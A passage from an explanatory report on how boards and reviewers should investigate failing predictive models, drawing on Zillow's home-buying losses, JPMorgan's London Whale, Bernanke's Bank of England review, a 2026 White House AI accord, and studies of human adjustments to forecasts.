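3. Other models forecast how long the house would take to sell and how its value would change in the meantime.
4. If the owner was interested, an inspector listed the necessary repairs, and Zillow subtracted their cost from the offer.

Owners could choose a closing date up to 90 days away, and Zillow then had to repair the house, advertise it and find a buyer. It therefore needed to know what the house would sell for several months later, whereas the Zestimate estimates today's value. In February 2021 Zillow nevertheless began using the Zestimate as the initial cash offer on some homes, and by June about 900,000 homes were eligible. A reviewer checking whether the Zestimate was used beyond its intended purpose should test it against current sale prices and test the forecast of price changes separately, because good results on current prices would not show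 whether the forecast was accurate.

In early 2021 Zillow's chief analytics officer said that homes whose owners had refused its offers were selling within 1% of those offers, and its chief operating officer called the two figures virtually the same. In the example above, refused houses would sell for about 4% more than the offer. Zillow's result suggests that selection was weaker than in the example, or that its offers were already high enough to hide the effect. The same comparison for the houses it bought would help to show which, but a rising market complicates both comparisons.

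### Growth targets and the overlays

In 2019 Rich Barton, a Zillow co-founder who had just returned as chief executive, set a goal of $20 billion in revenue within five years and 5,000 homes bought and sold each month. Zillow aimed to gain or lose no more than 2% on each house and to profit from fees and from services such as mortgages. Such a business needs many houses to cover its costs and has little room for error.

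In the first quarter of 2021 Zillow earned 5.49% on each house before interest, far above its target range. House prices were rising faster than its models predicted, so its offers were too low and many owners refused them. It bought only 1,856 homes and, according to the complaint, fell behind both its own plan and Opendoor. One executive reportedly called the situation "code red". Although profitable, this was a forecasting error, probably caused by drift.

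Zillow told investors that it was refining its models to catch up with the market, and in June it launched a new Zestimate built on neural networks. The investors allege that Zillow actually relied on a cruder method called "Project Ketchup", in which management added automatic overlays to the prices that its algorithm and analysts had produced. A former data scientist said that the first overlay, around the end of May, averaged about 4%, and that the total reached 7% to 8% by July. An analyst recalled pricing a house at $800,000 and seeing the system add $75,000, which he could not change.

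Zillow bought 3,805 homes in the second quarter and 9,680 in the third.

### The losses and the closure

On 18 October 2021 Zillow announced that it would sign no more contracts to buy homes that year because of a backlog in renovations. On 2 November it closed its home-buying business, Zillow Offers. In its third-quarter results, Zillow Group (2021) reported a write-down of about $304 million because it had paid more for homes bought that quarter than it now expected to sell them for. The segment that included Zillow Offers lost $422 million before tax in the quarter. Zillow expected another $240 million to $265 million of losses in the fourth quarter, mainly on homes it had not yet bought, and planned to cut about a quarter of its workforce.

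Zillow also had a large stock of unsold houses. It sold only 3,032 homes in the quarter (Michigan Public, 2021). It owned around 9,800 and had 8,200 more under contract (RISMedia, 2021, citing the *Wall Street Journal*).

The $304 million comes to about $31,000 for each home bought in the quarter. That amount doesn't measure the forecasting error alone, because accountants deduct the expected cost of selling such houses when they value them. The district court's ruling, reprinted in Zillow Group's *Appendix* (2026), repeats the complaint's figure of 5% to 7% for the average overpayment.

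Barton's explanation was that "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated". The company's second reason, quoted in ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*, was that reaching a profitable size would have taken too much capital and made earnings too volatile. Barton's argument was therefore partly about the future, since a company can survive a 5% error on 2,000 houses a quarter much more easily than on 15,000 (5,000 a month).

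### The rival explanations

A turning market is the explanation closest to Barton's. American house prices kept rising in the second half of 2021, but more slowly than in the spring. That slowdown is enough to cause a large error. If a company expects prices to rise by 2% a month for four months and they rise by 1% a month, its estimate will be about 4% too high. The errors also changed direction within two quarters, as they should if prices were unpredictable, but overlays added between those quarters would produce the same pattern.

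Zillow could also have lost money because sellers knew about problems that the model may not have accounted for, such as a damp cellar or noise next door. But sellers had held this advantage since 2018, and Zillow was earning more than it wanted in early 2021, so the advantage alone can't explain the sudden change. Higher offers could have made the problem worse by attracting more of these sellers, or rapid price growth could have covered the earlier losses.

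The overlays fit the timing best. Purchases more than doubled in each of the two quarters after they allegedly began, and the overpayment was about as large as the overlays, as the district court noted. That match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the offers had been too low beforehand. Zillow's result went from a gain of 5.49% to a loss of perhaps 5% to 7%, a swing of roughly 10.5 to 12.5 points. Overlays of 7% to 8% would explain most of it but leave between 2.5 and 5.5 points for other causes. (This is only a rough calculation, since the first figure is a return after costs and the others are averages from the complaint.)

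The purpose of the overlays is also unclear. The investors say they were meant to win more houses whatever the market was doing. But the same former data scientist said Zillow had concluded that it was underestimating price growth. The analyst believed the additions reflected where the machine-learning team expected prices to be in 60 to 90 days, though he could give no specific basis for this. When analysts complained that the additions were too large, that team reportedly insisted they were correct. If the analyst was right, the overlay was a bad forecast, and the dispute over whether the model failed or management overrode it is partly about what to call the overlay.

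The analyst also reviewed houses that had failed to sell after 60 or 90 days. He always blamed the overlay and concluded that the houses would have sold at his own price. He may have been right, but he was judging his own work, and Zillow assessed him on the accuracy of his valuations. He looked only at unsold houses, which are the most likely to be overpriced whatever the cause. A fair test would have included the houses that sold quickly with an overlay.

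Renovation delays are the remaining explanation. Zillow blamed shortages of labour and materials. The investors allege that contractors went to competitors because Zillow had cut the rates it paid them, by about 20% according to one former employee. According to a press report quoted in the complaint, an average house cost $225 a day to hold, so a 60-day delay would cost $13,500, slightly more than the selection effect in the worked example. A delay also makes the original forecast less relevant, because a price predicted for September is a poor guide to the price in January.

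Zillow allegedly raised offers through its repair estimates too. Former employees said it planned fewer repairs and sometimes waived the deduction for them. An owner would then receive more money even if the model, the analyst and the overlay stayed the same. Reviewers could not detect this by removing the official overlay from the records, so they would also have to compare the repair deductions with the repairs the houses needed.

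### Opendoor in 2021 and 2022

Opendoor bought houses in the same national market and faced the same shortage of builders. In the third quarter of 2021, it reported buying about 15,000 homes, over 50% more than Zillow. It reported a gross profit of about $200 million and a net loss of about $57 million, with no write-down close to the size of Zillow's.

This is strong evidence that Zillow's losses that quarter were avoidable. It doesn't show which of Zillow's choices caused them, since Opendoor may have had better forecasts, smaller additions to its offers, better relations with contractors or a luckier mix of cities. A contractor quoted in the complaint said that Opendoor and Redfin, another competitor, often paid more than Zillow for the same work.

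A year later, mortgage rates had roughly doubled, prices were falling in many American cities, and Opendoor's results looked much worse. In the third quarter of 2022 it wrote down its houses by about $570 million and reported a net loss of about $930 million. Barton had worried about this kind of volatility, so he may have had a good reason for closing the business even if he explained the 2021 losses poorly.

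### What the lawsuit has established

The investors are suing over what Zillow told them about its pricing between August and November 2021. They say it credited better models for purchases that it had really won with overlays. The trial court allowed them to sue as a group in August 2024, and their law firm, Hagens Berman (2024), reported a stay that November while Zillow appealed. Zillow lost the appeal in September 2025. On 5 October 2026, the Supreme Court refused to hear the case (*Zillow Group, Inc., et al., Petitioners v. Jeremy Jaeger*, 2026).

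None of these decisions settles why the forecasts failed. Zillow asked the Supreme Court only about the standard for letting investors sue together (Real Estate News, 2026). The investors themselves note in their *Brief in Opposition* (2026) that Zillow can still dispute the effect on its share price before and during a trial.

Zillow argued in the appeal that it had not revealed its manual overlays until 9 and 17 November 2021, after the period covered by the lawsuit. This argument presupposes that Zillow used overlays, but it doesn't show how large they were, why management introduced them or how much of the loss they caused.

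### What an independent review would have needed

No independent review of Zillow's pricing model appears to have been published. The lawsuit may make more documents public, but lawyers will select them to show whether Zillow misled investors, not why it overpaid.

A reviewer would need a record of every offer, including those that owners refused. The record should give the Zestimate, the analyst's price, the predicted price change, the overlay, the repair deduction and the final offer, each with its date. For the houses Zillow bought, she would add the planned and actual dates of repair and sale, and the resale price. For many of the houses it didn't buy, she could find later sale prices in public records. She would also need the documents in which staff worked out the overlays, which would show whether staff were trying to predict prices or to meet a purchasing target.

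With these records she could calculate the error at each step. If the price before the overlay was too high in the third quarter, the error came from the forecast. If that price was about right but the final offer was too high, the error came from the overlay. If both were right for the planned resale date but the houses sold months later for less, delay was an important cause. To check for selection, she would compare the houses Zillow bought with those it didn't, within the same city and month, to see whether the errors in the price before the overlay differed.

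Zillow allegedly introduced the overlays gradually, which would help her. The analyst said the system added them to about 10% of offers at first, nearly half by the summer and 90% by September. If so, Zillow spent the summer buying similar houses in the same places with and without an overlay. If the houses without one also lost 5%, that would be strong evidence against the investors' account, whereas if they roughly broke even, it would be strong evidence against Barton's.

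That comparison has a weakness, since Zillow probably didn't choose the houses for overlays at random. It may have added the most where it expected prices to rise fastest, and those places could have had the sharpest slowdown. The reviewer could reduce the problem by comparing houses in the same neighbourhood and price range, but she could have removed it entirely only if Zillow had assigned the overlays at random.

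## What a supervisory board does with the findings

Suppose the car company's reviewers report in August. They attribute about €450 of the €700 error to missing accident histories and €150 to drift, and they can't explain the other €100. The supervisory board has to decide what happens to the model and how the company will price cars in the meantime.

The board could let the model continue unchanged, limit it to certain cars or lower offers, pause it, or withdraw it for good. It can also order a repair alongside any of these except withdrawal. A repair might take anywhere from a week, to correct the treatment of blank accident fields, to a year, to build a new model. If the board chooses a pause, it should state what would end it. Otherwise the model may return to use without a repair, or stay paused indefinitely although nobody decided to withdraw it.

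### Comparing the model with its actual substitute

Suppose the repair will take three months. The company has already gone back to offering 85% of each estimate. Its buyers could price cars by hand, and past records show that their estimates are only €300 too high on average. But they can price just 400 cars a week, and they would need extra help costing €8,000. Every car in this example resells for €9,300 after €300 of cleaning and repairs. More sellers accept higher offers.

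| Method | Offers a week | Cars bought | Profit per car | Extra staff cost | Weekly result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect model | 1,000 | 50 | €1,095 | None | €54,750 |
| Faulty model | 1,000 | 80 | €500 | None | €40,000 |
| Buyers, by hand | 400 | 26 | €840 | €8,000 | €13,840 |
| No purchases | 0 | 0 | – | None | €0 |

The faulty model earns €14,750 a week less than a perfect one would, but a perfect model isn't one of the options. A board that looked only at this gap might withdraw the model and leave pricing to the buyers, which would lose another €26,160 a week. The buyers are more accurate than the model, but they can't make enough offers to replace it.

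Pricing by hand would become better than using the model if the profit on the model's purchases fell below about €170 a car and the buyers kept their own profit at €840. The board could therefore decide now that the buyers will take over if the model's profit falls below €200.

This comparison is harder for models that score people, because the accuracy of the substitute is often unknown. Before withdrawing a reoffending score, a board could ask staff to judge a few hundred old cases without seeing the scores or the outcomes, then compare their accuracy with the model's. This could be done in weeks, because the outcomes are already known. Even if the staff make more mistakes, the board can't keep a model with certain other faults, such as unlawful discrimination.

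### What the board needs from the report

The report should describe the harm in units directors can weigh, such as euros lost or people placed in the wrong category, and identify who bore it. It should also state how confident the reviewers are about each cause. If the board repairs only the accident data, it should expect an error of about €250 to remain. An error of €600 after the repair would suggest that the diagnosis was wrong. For each option, the board needs to know the cost, how long it would take and how well the substitute is likely to perform.

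Any disagreement among the reviewers also belongs in the report, because it gives the board a reason to check the estimates later. Suppose one reviewer thinks that drift caused most of the error. If she is right, the estimates will stay far too high after the company repairs the accident data, and the board will see this within a few months if it checks.

Finally, the board needs a list of repairs. The car company's might begin like this.

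| Repair | Owner | Due | Test for closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat a blank accident history as unknown | Head of data | 15 September | 100 test cars with blank fields no longer receive the "no accidents" price |
| Send an alert when blanks exceed 5% | Head of operations | 30 September | A deliberately damaged data feed triggers the alert within a day |
| Require board approval for offers above 90% of the estimate | Finance director | 30 September | An attempt to enter 95% without approval fails |
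| Refit the model on recent prices | Head of modelling | 30 November | Average error is within 2% of the resale price in every price band |

Each finding needs a test that its repair could fail. A repair described only as "improve data quality" is poorly defined, because its owner could declare it finished at any time. Someone other than the owner should run the test, and the finding should stay open until the repair passes.

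### The board's powers and duties

Section 111 of the German Stock Corporation Act allows a supervisory board to examine the company's books, records and assets. The board may assign this work to individual members or, for particular tasks, to outside experts. At the car company, the board could therefore demand the pricing records and hire its own statistician, even if management objected.

The same section prevents the supervisory board from taking over management, so it can't instruct the engineers to switch the model off. But it can require the management board to get its consent for certain kinds of transaction, which might include buying more than a set number of cars a month. It can also dismiss members of the management board for good cause.

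American law deals less with a board's tools than with when directors are liable. Many large companies are incorporated in Delaware, where the *Caremark* decision of 1996 established a duty of oversight. Directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings important information to the board. They can be personally liable if they make no such effort or if they consciously ignore the information they receive.

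In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a shareholder of the ice-cream maker Blue Bell to pursue such a claim after contaminated products killed three people. According to the complaint, managers had received worrying test results, but the board had no committee for food safety and no regular process for hearing about it. The court did not rule on whether the directors were liable.

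Directors are less likely to be held liable when a model only loses money than when it endangers people. In 2009 a Delaware court dismissed oversight claims against Citigroup's directors over losses on subprime mortgages, because misjudging a business risk is not in itself bad faith. A pricing model that overpays for cars is more like the Citigroup case than a hospital alert that misses sepsis, which endangers people as contaminated food does. In either case, directors would find it hard to claim they had not been warned once an independent review has reported.

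SR 11-7, the guidance American banking supervisors issued in 2011, called on a bank's board and senior management to set up a framework for managing model risk. Management was to report regularly to the board on significant model risk, and directors were to ensure that it stayed within their tolerance. In 2026 the Federal Reserve and other agencies replaced SR 11-7 with guidance that gives the board no duties. The new guidance recommends clear responsibilities but lets each bank decide who holds them.

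The British principles still call for the board to approve the bank's policy on models, set its appetite for model risk and receive regular reports. They also require the bank to make a senior manager accountable for the whole framework. This seems the better arrangement after a failure, because the board needs to have set a limit to tell whether management exceeded it.

American boards do appear in newer material on generative and agentic AI. In November 2026 the OCC (2026) issued a framework to help bank examiners assess such systems. National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that the framework's oversight questions include whether reports reach the board, but that it creates no new requirements. The framework does not cover a conventional model for predicting loan defaults.

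### JPMorgan's two reports

In 2012 the American bank JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay their debts. A London office of its Chief Investment Office had built up the position. The bank measured the risk with a value-at-risk model, which used conventional statistics rather than machine learning to estimate a loss that the portfolio should rarely exceed in a day.

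In January 2012 the unit was exceeding its risk limit. The bank then introduced a new model that cut the estimated risk by about half, which brought the unit back under the limit while it kept enlarging its position. The bank later found that a spreadsheet formula for measuring how much a rate had changed divided the change by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average, so the result was half what it should have been.

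JPMorgan published two reports on the losses in January 2013. A management task force wrote the first after interviewing staff, reading emails and analysing the trades. JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) shows that the task force had concluded by July 2012 that the unit's judgement was poor and that scrutiny had not kept up with the portfolio's complexity. A committee of the board wrote the second report, which dealt with the board's own conduct. The two groups met regularly while they worked.

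Neither report was independent in the sense used here. *JPMorgan's London Whale review* (Gandel, 2013) points out that the task force's leader, Michael Cavanagh, worked directly under the chief executive, Jamie Dimon. The task force criticised Dimon for not testing what his executives told him, but it put much of the blame on junior staff and people who had left. The directors concluded that their own practices had met the required standard and had not caused the losses.

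Harvey Pitt, a former head of the American markets regulator, told Gandel that an internal review was "incomprehensible". He thought that using outside law firms didn't help, because the bank's employees still directed the work. Simon Lorne, the regulator's former general counsel, defended the choice, arguing that public authorities were investigating anyway and that the bank was entitled to present its own account.

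Lorne was right that others would fill the gaps. A Senate subcommittee published a much more critical account that March. A passage quoted in Insider Monkey's *A 3,000 Word, 48-Point Analysis Of The Whale Trade Investigation* describes an untested model that its own developer operated at the portfolio manager's request. But most companies can't count on a Senate investigation. The management report was still useful since it explained the spreadsheet error in detail. The board committee's report is much weaker evidence because the directors were judging themselves.

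The board acted, setting Dimon's pay for 2012 at $11.5 million. ABF Journal (2013) reported that his incentive pay fell by 53.5%. The reports' recommendations overlapped with orders that two regulators had just imposed, and JPMorgan Chase told investors that it had made some of the required repairs and was working on others. The orders gave the regulators a reason to check the repairs, whereas most boards have to arrange such checks themselves.

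### The Bank of England and Ben Bernanke

In May 2021 the Bank of England expected inflation to reach about 2.5% at the end of the year. Inflation reached 5.4% in December and 11.1% in October 2022. In 2023 the Bank's Court of Directors, a mostly non-executive board that oversees the organisation but doesn't set interest rates, commissioned a review and chose Ben Bernanke, who had chaired the Federal Reserve until 2014, to lead it.

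Bernanke was much more independent than JPMorgan's task force. He had not built the Bank of England's models or used them to set British interest rates, though he came from the same profession as the people he was reviewing. The Bank's own evaluation office supported him, which gave him access to staff and documents.

Ben Bernanke's report, *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, appeared in April 2024. The Bank's central model, COMPASS, combined economic theory with statistical estimates and did not use machine learning. Staff produced the published forecasts by supplementing COMPASS with other models and many judgements of their own.

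Bernanke compared the Bank's forecasts with those of other central banks and outside forecasters. Their accuracy had worsened in much the same way, and he thought unusually large errors were probably inevitable after the pandemic and the rise in energy prices. He still found that important software was out of date, that COMPASS had significant shortcomings, and that staff spent too much effort working around both.

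He made 12 recommendations. He advised the Bank to modernise its data software as a high priority, replace or thoroughly overhaul COMPASS, and regularly examine its past errors. He also advised it to publish alternative scenarios, put less emphasis on a single central forecast, and drop its fan charts, which show uncertainty as widening bands around that forecast. He suggested introducing the changes in stages.

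The Bank committed to acting on all 12 recommendations. In May 2025 it published two scenarios alongside its main forecast, one with weaker demand and one with more persistent inflation. From November 2025, each member of the interest-rate committee had a paragraph in the published minutes to explain their vote. By the start of 2026, the clearest changes were in what the Bank published.

New software and models take longer, and outsiders can't easily judge them. Any reader can check whether a report includes a scenario, but a new model could be in use for years before anyone knew whether it forecast better than COMPASS. The Court therefore still has work to do on the recommendations that attract the least public attention.

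### The White House accord

The *White House Accord on Super Intelligence*, a one-page voluntary agreement, gives boards a similar role at large AI companies. President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. It concerns dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons rather than inaccurate forecasts, but its structure would also suit a pricing model.

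The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* reproduces the four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and ensures that the company makes the repairs.

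The fourth layer is the most relevant here. The committee hears from the auditors as well as the people running the controls, so it doesn't rely on managers alone for information.

The accord is weaker on enforcement. It imposes no penalties and assigns no agency to check compliance, as National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* suggests that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, could act against a company that broke its public promise. That may be possible, but it is hard to tell whether a company has broken a promise to have "robust" controls.

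The accord also does not define who may act as an auditor or what independence requires. Desai (2026) argues in *Schellman CEO* that two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Her firm sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but she is right about the gap. A company could hire the firm that designed its controls to audit them and still claim to have kept its promise.

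Plaintiffs have also sued over alleged coordination among AI developers to slow development. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that the signatories' plan to meet regularly and set standards may raise further antitrust concerns.

The companies and the government agreed on dates at a meeting on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company was to form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the controls were due by 31 January 2027, and the companies would "aim" to have their board committees meet by then.

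These dates make the accord easier to check, but the deadline for hiring auditors falls a month before the deadline for the standards, so an auditor might have to agree on the scope of the work without knowing what to test against. A board committee could also meet on time and accomplish very little, so a better milestone would require it to publish how many problems the auditors had found and how many remained open.

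### How findings get lost

A good report can change nothing if managers control what the board hears. On 10 May 2012 JPMorgan disclosed a trading loss of about $2 billion and declared that its disclosure controls were effective, according to an order by the SEC, the American markets regulator. The SEC concluded that senior managers had not adequately informed the board's audit committee of what they were learning about problems in the London unit.

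At the car company, the reviewers should therefore write the board's summary themselves and present it with managers out of the room for at least part of the meeting. Managers can reply afterwards.

Papers can also be too technical to act on. A director who reads that an AUC has fallen from 0.75 to 0.68 may not know whether to worry. It is more useful to report how many extra people the organisation will wrongly treat as high-risk each year, and what happens to them. Reducing the findings to a single amber rating is no better, because it hides the size of the harm and the reviewers' doubts. The board should hire someone to question the analysis if no director is able to.

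Organisations can also record a finding as resolved without checking that anyone fixed the problem. Before JPMorgan introduced its new risk model, internal reviewers noticed that staff had to copy data between spreadsheets by hand. They approved the model anyway and called for the process to be automated. After the losses, they discovered that nobody had done so.

Even an open and well-understood finding can go unaddressed for too long, as one did for seven months at the Dutch probation services. The board can reduce this risk by deciding in advance what happens when a repair is late. For instance, the car company might stop buying cars with blank accident histories on 16 September if the first repair has not passed its test by then. Internal auditors could also repeat a few of the tests six months later, in case a software update has undone the repair.

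### Do reviews improve later forecasts?

No published study appears to measure whether a board-ordered review makes later forecasts more accurate. Such a study would be difficult because organisations order reviews after unusually bad periods, and errors often shrink after those periods with or without a review. The Bank of England's inflation forecasts could easily improve once energy prices settle, even if Bernanke's recommendations had no effect.

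Comparing the Bank with other forecasters over the same years would help, as it did in Bernanke's analysis. But one central bank is a very small sample, and the other forecasters may have learned from the same mistakes. JPMorgan would be even harder to study because its model kept changing. By 2013 it was using at least its fourth risk model for the position since January 2012, according to Better Markets' *JPMorgan Switches Risk Model Again After Whale Loss*.

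A company can measure the effect of its repairs to a model. The car company could keep a frozen copy of the old model running alongside the repaired one, hide the old model's estimates from staff, and compare both models' estimates with the resale prices of the same cars. If the repaired model's mean error is €100 and the old one's is still €700, the repairs probably worked. If the old model's error has also fallen to €100, the market has changed and the repairs may have done nothing.

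## What happens when staff adjust business forecasts

While the engineers repair the car company's model, management will probably ask the buyers to correct its estimates, which seems prudent because the buyers know cars and the model has just failed. The best evidence on whether such corrections would work comes from demand planners, the staff who turn a computer's sales forecast into a plan for what to make or stock. Their employers often store both the original and corrected forecasts, so researchers can compare each with actual sales.

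### Four companies and 66,000 forecasts

Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, studied four companies based in Britain: a drug firm, a food manufacturer, a maker of cleaning products and a national retailer. At each company, software used a simple statistical method to forecast sales from past sales. Staff then met to discuss the forecast and changed it if they saw a reason to.

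An earlier version of the study, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), gives detailed figures for 66,068 forecasts of 1,536 products. The three manufacturers forecast a month ahead, and their staff adjusted between 61% and 92% of the forecasts. The retailer forecast a week ahead, and its staff adjusted 14% of forecasts in one group of products and 8% in another. In the table, an error is the gap between forecast and sales as a percentage of sales. An adjustment went the wrong way if staff raised a forecast already too high or lowered one already too low.

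| Adjustments | Number | Mean error, before and after | Median error, before and after | Wrong way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 4,013 | 29.1% → 39.6% | 20.2% → 17.6% | 34% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 3,392 | 46.9% → 26.6% | 20.7% → 15.7% | 28% |
| Retailer, upward | 3,049 | 32.1% → 64.9% | 21.2% → 43.2% | 51% |
| Retailer, downward | 2,409 | 40.9% → 28.5% | 25.0% → 20.9% | 21% |

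Downward adjustments by staff improved forecasts everywhere. At the manufacturers, upward adjustments lowered the median error but raised the mean, because a minority of them made forecasts much worse. Upward and downward adjustments together cut the manufacturers' mean error by 3.6 percentage points.

Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, calculate that a ban on upward adjustments would have raised those 3.6 points to more than 20. That appears to be the gain on the lowered forecasts alone. Averaged over all 7,405 forecasts that the manufacturers' staff adjusted, the gain is about 9 points (3,392 × 20.3 / 7,405), which is still large for a rule that requires no skill.

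Manufacturers' staff also chose the right direction more often when they made larger adjustments than usual. They were right for 74% of larger upward adjustments, compared with 55% of smaller ones. For downward adjustments, the figures were 79% and 63%. Fildes and Goodwin think this is because people need courage to make a large change, so they wait until they have a good reason. Many small changes seemed to them to come from people who wanted to show that they were doing their job. Each of these changes did little harm, but they took time. The drug company held 17 review meetings a month, which used about 80 hours of managers' time.

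Part of the gap between upward and downward adjustments probably comes from how the study measured errors. A forecast that is too low can't be more than 100% wrong, while one that is too high can be wrong by any amount. (A forecast of 50 when 10 are sold is 400% too high.) Recorded sales also make low forecasts look more accurate than they were. If staff lower a forecast from 100 to 60 and the shop stocks only 60, it may sell out and record sales of exactly 60, even though 90 customers wanted the product. Counting how many adjustments went the wrong way avoids the first problem, and the manufacturers' gap is then much smaller, with 34% of upward adjustments going the wrong way and 28% of downward ones. Fildes and Goodwin attribute the remaining difference to optimism, encouraged by colleagues in sales and marketing. Zillow's alleged overlays were also upward adjustments, made under pressure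 to buy more houses.

The retailer's upward adjustments look very poor when judged as sales predictions, which is unfair because its staff were often estimating how much stock would cover all but the highest demand. Someone who raised a forecast from 500 to 550 to avoid empty shelves was not predicting sales of 550. The company had not defined "forecast", so other managers could easily have misread the figures too.

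The retailer's downward adjustments were more accurate than the software's forecasts, but repeating the previous week's sales would have been more accurate than either, with a mean error of 24.5%. An organisation that compares its staff only with a poor model may wrongly conclude that they forecast well.

### Overrides and profit

A more accurate forecast doesn't always earn more money. Two randomised experiments at car-parts sellers measured profit directly and had opposite results.

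The first study, Kesavan and Kushwaha's *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (2020), tested a tool that picked out poorly selling products for removal from particular stores. A retailer's merchants, who choose its stock, could overrule the tool, and did so more than half the time. According to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), the trial lasted 12 months and covered more than 30,000 products. The retailer followed the merchants' overrides in some stores and ignored them in a random selection of others.

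The merchants' overrides reduced profit by 5.77% overall, but raised it by more than 23% for products new to the market. The overall result was negative because most of the range was mature or declining products, on which the merchants did worse than the tool.

The explanation is that parts manufacturers learn which new parts are selling before the retailer has any sales history for its software to use. While a car is under warranty, its owner goes to a dealer for repairs, and the dealer buys the parts from these manufacturers. The retailer's merchants talk to the manufacturers regularly and can ask them what is selling. The main reason to let people change a forecast is that they can have private information the model lacks.

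*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) reports the second experiment, in which the merchants could change the demand forecast that an algorithm then used to set stock levels. Their changes increased profit by 4.92% on average compared with leaving everything to the software.

This gain was uneven, according to the web appendix by Kesavan and colleagues, which covers 17,476 products and 24 merchants. The 10% of products that had earned the most the year before accounted for about two-thirds of the gain, and the top 20% accounted for nearly all of it. In three of the lower-earning tenths, the merchants' changes reduced profit. The merchants changed about 80% of the forecasts for established products, regardless of how much those products earned.

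The results may have been opposite because the merchants stepped in at different points. In 2020 they could reverse the final decision, and they may have protected products they had chosen themselves. In 2025 they changed only the estimate, and the decision rule still included the cost of holding stock. But the tasks also differed in other ways, so two experiments aren't enough to establish the reason.

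There is less evidence on ordering and pricing. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), a field experiment on automatic stock orders, found that store managers delayed orders the system recommended and rushed to place others it hadn't recommended. A reviewer who compared only order quantities would miss this. *Automation, Decision Making and Business to Business Pricing* found that a pricing model usually earned more than salespeople did, except on uncommon products and with unfamiliar clients. A model has little history to learn from in those cases, as with the new car parts.

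### Private information against noise

Suppose a shop's model forecasts sales of 100 bottles of lemonade every week, and the manager changes the forecast four times.

| Manager's reason | Manager's forecast | Sales | Model's error | Manager's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roadworks will close the street | 60 | 65 | 35 | 5 |
| Head office has planned a discount and not told the model | 140 | 130 | 30 | 10 |
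| Sales happened to be high last week | 115 | 98 | 2 | 17 |
| He hopes a new display will attract people | 120 | 104 | 4 | 16 |

The manager's average error is 12 bottles, against about 18 for the model, so his changes improved accuracy overall, even though half of them made the forecasts worse. If he had left the last two forecasts alone, his average error would have been about 5.

Kesavan and colleagues give a general condition for when changes help. Let e be the model's error (forecast minus sales) and a the amount a person adds to the forecast, negative for a reduction. The error after the change is e + a, and if average bias is small, what matters is how widely it varies:

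variance of the new error = var(e) + var(a) + 2 × cov(e, a)

The covariance, cov(e, a), is negative when people tend to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. The second term, var(a), is always positive, because every change adds some variation of its own. Adjustments therefore reduce the variance only if

cov(e, a) < −½ × var(a)

The merchants in the second experiment met this condition. Their changes added 2,361 to the variance of the error, but the covariance term removed 4,130, for a net reduction of about 1,770.

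Adjusting forecasts in response to random variation makes them less accurate. Suppose weekly lemonade sales vary at random around 100 bottles, typically by 10 (a variance of 100), and the model always forecasts 100. A manager moves each forecast halfway towards last week's sales, so his adjustments have a variance of 25. Last week's sales don't help predict this week's, so his adjustments have zero covariance with the model's errors. The error variance therefore rises from 100 to 125, and the typical error from 10 bottles to 11.2.

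People find it hard to resist adjusting forecasts in response to random movements, because they can usually think of a reason for them. Fildes and Goodwin heard planners say that sales had risen one year because customers stocked up before a price increase, then explain why customers had not done so the year before.

Forecasters can misjudge a promotion even when they have real information, and not only through optimism. In the experiments reported in *Use and misuse of information* (2016), forecasters knew the average increase in sales from past promotions, but other details about the products distracted them and they underestimated the effect.

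### Have better models changed the result?

Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl (2022), in *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting*, studied 30 million forecasts that a machine-learning system made for a European retailer in 2019, each for one product in one store on one day. On average, the planners' adjustments did not improve accuracy. Large increases were common and often wrong, while large decreases were rarer and generally more accurate, much as in the British companies.

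According to *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI*, a summary from KLU, the university of two of the researchers, planners adjusted about 5% of the forecasts, and only half of those changes helped. Planners often adjusted for weather or discounts that the system had already taken into account. At the lemonade shop, this would mean raising the forecast for a discount that the model had already included, which would count the discount twice. When planners knew about something that was not in the data, such as a local event or a competitor's plans, their chance of improving the forecast rose above 70%.

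It makes sense that better models would leave less for people to add. Suppose the shop manager makes his own estimate, which typically misses by 15 bottles. If he uses it instead of the forecast from a model that misses by 20, the forecasts improve. If the company then buys a model that misses by 10, replacing its forecasts with his own makes them worse. He could still improve on the new model by adjusting its forecasts. If his errors are unrelated to the model's, moving a third of the way from its forecast to his own would reduce the typical error to about 8.3 bottles. But he would have to give his own estimate less weight than before, and he may not know how accurate the new model is.

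The field studies are consistent with this account but don't prove it. Staff at the manufacturers gained 3.6 points over a simple statistical method, while planners at the European retailer gained nothing over machine learning. However, the manufacturers forecast monthly sales for a whole company, and the retailer forecast daily sales for single stores. *Human Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction* (Revilla, Saenz and Seifert, 2023) reports a retail field experiment in which people added most to machine-learning forecasts when the horizon was long and uncertainty was low, and least when the horizon was short and uncertainty was high. The forecast horizon could therefore explain some of the difference between the manufacturers and the retailer.

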